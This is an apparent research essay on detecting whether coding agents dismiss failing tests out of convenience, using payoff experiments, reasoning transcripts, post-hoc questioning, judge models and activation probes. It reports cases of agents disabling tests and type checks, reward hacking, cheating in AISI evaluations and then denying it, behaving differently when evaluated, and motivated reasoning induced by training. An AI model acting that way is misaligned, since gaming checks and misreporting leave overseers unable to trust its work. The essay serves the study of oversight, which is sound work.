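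Both measures are necessary because awareness can go unstated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to behave differently in evaluations, which sometimes did so without mentioning that it was being evaluated. The paper also cites earlier work in which researchers altered models' internal activity to change their awareness of being tested. This changed the models' behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models, so there is no standard correction.

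If agents realise they are in an experiment equally often in every version, that awareness probably can't explain why their verdicts differ between incentives, though the difference might be larger or smaller in real work. If they realise it more often when dismissing the test is convenient, an honest-looking verdict in that version may only show that the agent was being careful. Placing the failing test inside a real project would help make the experiment harder to recognise, as would using incentives that occur in ordinary work, such as whether a test blocks a release.

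### How many verdicts are enough?

Suppose an agent rejects 20% of valid failing tests when dismissal gains nothing and 30% when it pays. The number of verdicts needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 independent verdicts per condition. The invented agent's rise from 10% to 40% would need only about 30.

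These numbers cover only valid tests. Estimating hit rates to the same precision requires a similar number of wrong tests. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, can do this calculation.

Repeated verdicts on the same test aren't independent, because some tests are easier to doubt than others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard adjustment, which multiplies the required number of verdicts by

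1 + ρ × (runs per test − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same test. If ρ is 0.3, the requirements become:

| Runs per test | Verdicts per condition | Different tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | about 1,070 | about 107 |
| 100 | about 8,900 | about 89 |

Going from 10 runs per test to 100 requires more than eight times as many verdicts but reduces the number of tests needed by only 18. However many runs the researcher adds, they will still need at least 87 different tests. Researchers running one experiment on AI code editing noticed this problem late. According to *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the original plan counted pairs of runs on 36 tasks, and its power estimate no longer applied once the analysis treated each task as one unit.

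The adjustment assumes that each condition uses different tests. Using every test in both conditions usually reduces the number of tests needed, because a test that is easy to doubt raises the dismissal rate in both, and this largely cancels out when they are compared. The researcher can calculate the payoff's effect on each test and average those effects, or resample whole tests with all their runs to estimate the uncertainty. Adding tests is still better than adding runs per test if the payoff affects some tests much more than others.

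Testing whether a payoff has a larger effect when the agent wrote the code takes more data. Suppose the payoff raises dismissals from 20% to 30% for the agent's own code but leaves them at 20% for somebody else's. Detecting that difference with the same power takes about 540 independent verdicts in each of four conditions, nearly four times as many in total as detecting the payoff's effect on the agent's own code alone. A first experiment should therefore give every agent failing tests of its own code and vary only the payoff. Later experiments can compare authors if the payoff has an effect.

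## Can the agent's reasoning or activations answer the question instead?

A payoff experiment takes hundreds of runs and produces a rate, but a developer often wants to know about one particular dismissal. The transcript may include the agent's written reasoning, and a developer who can run the model can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If the agent writes that it is dismissing a test to save work, that is strong evidence of a motive, but the lack of such a statement is weak evidence against one, because agents often leave their motives out. Activations can reveal influences that the text doesn't, but researchers have shown this for hints on multiple-choice questions, not for failing tests.

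### Admissions and silence

In one real session, an agent had to deal with type errors (mismatches between kinds of data) in a project's test files. It reasoned that it could fix them or add a comment to each file to turn off type checking, and it chose the comment to resolve the problem quickly. An agent that thought the checks were mistaken would have little reason to write this. But this agent might still have turned off the checks if fixing the errors had been just as quick, and only a rerun under that condition could show whether it would have.

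That session is one of 8,600 from real work with coding agents. In some of the others, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening a check on its own work, although nearly half of those cases came from one user. Agents that left tests out often argued that the tests covered unrelated files or had already been failing. As in *FeatureArc*, they rarely checked whether this was true, so most of these cases remained ambiguous.

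An agent that writes "I shouldn't disable this test" shows that it knows the rule. It may still believe that the test is wrong, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly did when it reversed a check in *ImpossibleBench*. Evidence of motivated dismissal would be a remark that connects the agent's verdict on the test to what the agent saves or gains from that verdict.

Suppose 20% of dismissals are motivated, and that agents admit the motive in 10% of those cases and write something similar in 0.5% of the others. An admission then raises the probability that a dismissal was motivated from 20% to 83%. The absence of an admission lowers it only to about 18%, because agents don't admit the motive in 90% of motivated dismissals.

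The real rates for dismissals are unknown, but agents that take other shortcuts are often silent or vague about them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Two judges labelled 681 runs as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In 59.3% of those runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. Including vaguer remarks, such as a worry about whether the result would generalise, raises the share to 92.4%. In 42.7%, the agent named the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy, so an agent can describe its action frankly without admitting fault.

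An agent can be much franker in its private reasoning than in its report to the user. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the reports from 192 of the 264 cheating runs left it unclear whether the agent had noticed the contradictory test. But agents recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of all cheating runs, so they must have noticed it in about 180 of the 192. So a final report that doesn't mention a problem is very poor evidence that the agent missed it.

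### Asking the agent afterwards

A developer could also ask the agent about its conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this after tests of hacking ability. Models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules of the task. An automated monitor, which AISI had checked against known examples, identified the runs in which a model tried to cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested did so at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

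When asked, the models didn't reliably acknowledge what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often said the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules, so a denial could be either an honest mistake about the rules or a false account of what happened.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a very different result on impossible coding tasks. When asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special-case code in all 55 cheating runs, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it unprompted in any of their 52 cheating runs. The difference may be due to the task or the question. A special case in a short program is easy to describe, and a request for a report isn't an accusation.

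Asking an agent is a reasonable way to find out what it did, but less useful for finding out why. To explain correctly why it rejected a test, the agent would have to know what it would have concluded if rejecting the test had saved no work.

Reading the reasoning from the original run avoids the problem of an agent inventing an answer later, but that reasoning can be incomplete. AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating, because it decides at each step how much to write. A reader could easily mistake this omission for concealment. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is far stronger evidence against an innocent explanation.

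### Training a model to want one answer

Researchers can study motivated reasoning more directly by creating the motive themselves. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to prefer certain answers. They then gave it a list of principles (a "constitution") that required the opposite.

| Training rewarded | The constitution asked for |
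|---|---|
| complying with harmful requests | avoiding harm |
| the safe option | the risky option |
| the risky option | the safe option |
| a smaller reward now | a larger reward later |
| a larger reward later | a smaller reward now |

Each version of the model trained on about 230 prompts for ten rounds. In each round, it wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and training made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The researchers tested it on about 60 new prompts per setting, with the constitution included.

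As training progressed, the models obeyed the constitution less and increasingly twisted its principles to justify what they had learned to do. In one case, a model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. Models trained to be cautious found reasons to ignore instructions to take risks, and models trained to take risks did the reverse, so a preference that Llama had before training can't explain both results.

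To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The model was given the constitution, the prompt and the reasoning. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46, but in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. The average score rose during training in all five settings.

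That is good agreement about which arguments look motivated, but it is weaker evidence that the scale measures motive, because a model that honestly misread the constitution would also produce a strained argument for the wrong answer. The experiment is persuasive mainly because the researchers knew what they had rewarded and could watch the reasoning change, and someone reading a single dismissal doesn't have that information.

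The prompts may also have made the effect larger. In the four settings about choices, the model had to say which answer it thought was right before working through the constitution, which encourages it to defend that answer. When told simply to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often. Motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, but less smoothly. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on one small model, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

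Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, such as an explanation that omits a hint the model used. Motivated reasoning can be faithful, because an explanation can accurately record reasoning that was biased towards one conclusion from the start. For example, an agent might sincerely report an objection to a failing test that it would never have looked for if the test had been easy to satisfy. Its stated reasoning would not reveal this, even if the agent left nothing out.

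Arguments of this kind can also mislead their readers. A small judge model sometimes flagged a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A larger judge rarely made this mistake. A developer who uses a model to review dismissals could guard against this by having it compare the test with the specification before it sees the agent's argument. That would catch more invalid dismissals, but it wouldn't show whether the agent made them for convenience or by mistake.

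### A problem noticed and left unresolved

Sometimes a transcript contains a contradiction that doesn't require anybody to guess what the agent wanted. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, look for cases in which an agent

1. explicitly acknowledges a conflict in its reasoning, and
2. takes an action that doesn't resolve that conflict.

In one example, an agent had to work out from data which variables in a network influence which others. The task said that nothing influences the variable U. The agent's method found two arrows pointing to U, and the agent noted that this contradicted the task. It then reversed both arrows without asking why the method had produced them. The result now matched what the task said about U, but the agent failed the task.

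An agent resolves the conflict if it gathers evidence, changes its plan to accommodate both sides, or argues explicitly for one side. It may also remain uncertain, say so and choose the best available option. These exceptions matter because careful agents often mention problems, and a detector that flagged every doubt would penalise them.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for the pattern in 44 transcripts of a Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agent working on command-line tasks.

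| Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict | Transcripts | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| strained coherence | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| no strained coherence | 28 | 13 (46%) |

Three of the flagged transcripts were also examples in the judge's instructions. Of the other 13 flagged runs, 12 failed, so the judge's success wasn't due to recognising its own examples.

A much simpler method, counting words such as "but", "however" and "contradicts", predicted failure about as well as the judge did. Runs with more of these words than the median failed 90% of the time, and the rest failed 39% of the time. Of the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the 16 that the judge flagged. With a second agent, based on Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the rest failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of that agent's 43 transcripts contained no written reasoning for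 the judge to read.

Pandya and colleagues say that predicting failure doesn't show that the judge has found strained coherence. Difficult tasks could produce both more expressions of doubt and more failures. No human annotators checked whether the flagged passages fitted the definition, so it is unknown how many of them the judge flagged correctly.

The definition would also miss many motivated dismissals. If an agent writes that the test of f agrees with the specification and then skips the test without explanation, that is a clear example of strained coherence. But if the agent adds that the test was probably written for an older version, it has given a reason to dismiss the test, and the judge may treat the conflict as resolved. The method would probably miss the Django agent's appeal to backward compatibility for the same reason. It is therefore best suited to careless dismissals, and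 even then the agent might have ignored the conflict out of haste, not because it preferred either verdict.

### What activations add

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something about a model from its activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They used three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and four collections of multiple-choice questions. Each hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already attributed to the model, or an answer in the question's metadata.

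The researchers labeled each case by asking the same question with and without the hint. If the hint pointed to B, the labels were as follows.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | motivated |
| B | B | aligned |
| A | A | resistant |

"Motivated" here means that the answer followed the hint, whether or not the model gained anything. The researchers used a keyword search to remove reasoning that mentioned an expert's opinion or the metadata, which left cases where the hint's influence is harder for a reader to detect.

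One set of probes used the model's activations from just after it read the prompt, and another used those from the end of its reasoning. For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the prompt, reasoning and answer, and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

The probes at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5-nano did. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma but smaller for Llama. The probes that ran before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which had read the full text. This suggests that the models often leaned towards the hinted answer before they wrote any argument for it. However, GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger reader might have narrowed or closed the gap.

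The researchers also tested whether the early probes could distinguish motivated cases from all the others, including cases where the model would resist the hint. The AUROC, the measure that Khullar and colleagues used for ratings of patches, was between 0.65 and 0.82. Even 0.82 would be too low to determine whether a single dismissal was motivated. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off halfway between them would catch 74% of motivated dismissals and wrongly flag 26% of the others. If one in five dismissals were motivated, only about 42% of the flagged ones would be motivated.

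Another probe predicted which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen on one set of questions, the probe's accuracy at one layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches an answer. But the probes could recover the hint even when the model hadn't followed it. Likewise, a probe might find that a coding agent has registered that rejecting a test would end the task, but an honest agent would register that too.

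A probe trained on hints may not work on failing tests. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested each probe on the same kind of hint, and they say it remains to be seen whether the results extend beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints. A coding agent reads thousands of lines of code and output, and its prompt may contain nothing like "an expert indicates the answer is A". The probe might also have learned to detect uncertainty, since models probably follow hints more often on questions they find hard. If so, it would flag every difficult judgement about a failing test.

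Probes still require counterfactual experiments, because every label in this study came from one. The probe learns from thousands of pairs of runs and then estimates how a pair would have turned out from only one of its runs.

### Checking the methods against each other

To get labels for a probe for motivated dismissal, a researcher would vary the agent's incentive to dismiss a failing test and check whether its verdict changed. The researcher would record the activations during those runs and train the probe to predict from them whether the incentive changed the verdict. Testing the probe on new projects and a different kind of incentive would show whether it had learned something general or just the wording of one incentive.

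Single pairs of runs would give poor labels if the agent's answers vary at random. Suppose it rejects a valid test in 20% of runs when dismissal gains nothing and in 30% when dismissal benefits the agent. In 24% of independent pairs, the agent will accept the test when dismissal gains nothing and reject it when dismissal is beneficial, which looks like a motive. In 14%, it will do the reverse. More than half of the apparent cases of motive could therefore be chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin reduced this problem by making their models always choose the most likely next token. With an agent that samples its answers, the researcher could run each test many times under both conditions and train the probe to predict the difference in rejection rates.

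If the incentive to dismiss a test never makes the agent less likely to do so, the same two rates imply that 10 of every 30 dismissals made with the incentive depend on it. The experiment doesn't identify which 10, but the agent's reasoning might help. If remarks about saving time appear in 9 of those 30 dismissals but in only 1 of the 20 made without the incentive, they are a useful sign of motive. If they are equally common in both versions, they may just be something the agent tends to write.

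Experiments can also show how much an agent's conduct depends on its instructions, which its reasoning may not reveal. The agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* nearly always recognised that a test contradicted the specification before they cheated, which makes the cheating look deliberate. But their instructions also said that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed. With one added sentence giving the specification priority, no agent cheated in any of 280 runs. Cheating would still have gained acceptance, so a wish to pass can't fully explain the earlier cheating. Many agents may have thought the user wanted the tests satisfied. The added sentence may also have worked as a stricter rule against a shortcut they already knew was wrong.

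Howe and Carroll's method could test all of these approaches. Researchers could train one copy of a coding model with rewards for dismissing failing tests whenever that ends the task, and another with rewards for accurate verdicts, so they would know which copy had learned to favour convenience. If payoff variation, a reader of the reasoning or a probe couldn't tell the two copies apart, its failure to find a convenience motive in an ordinary agent would be weak evidence that the agent had none.
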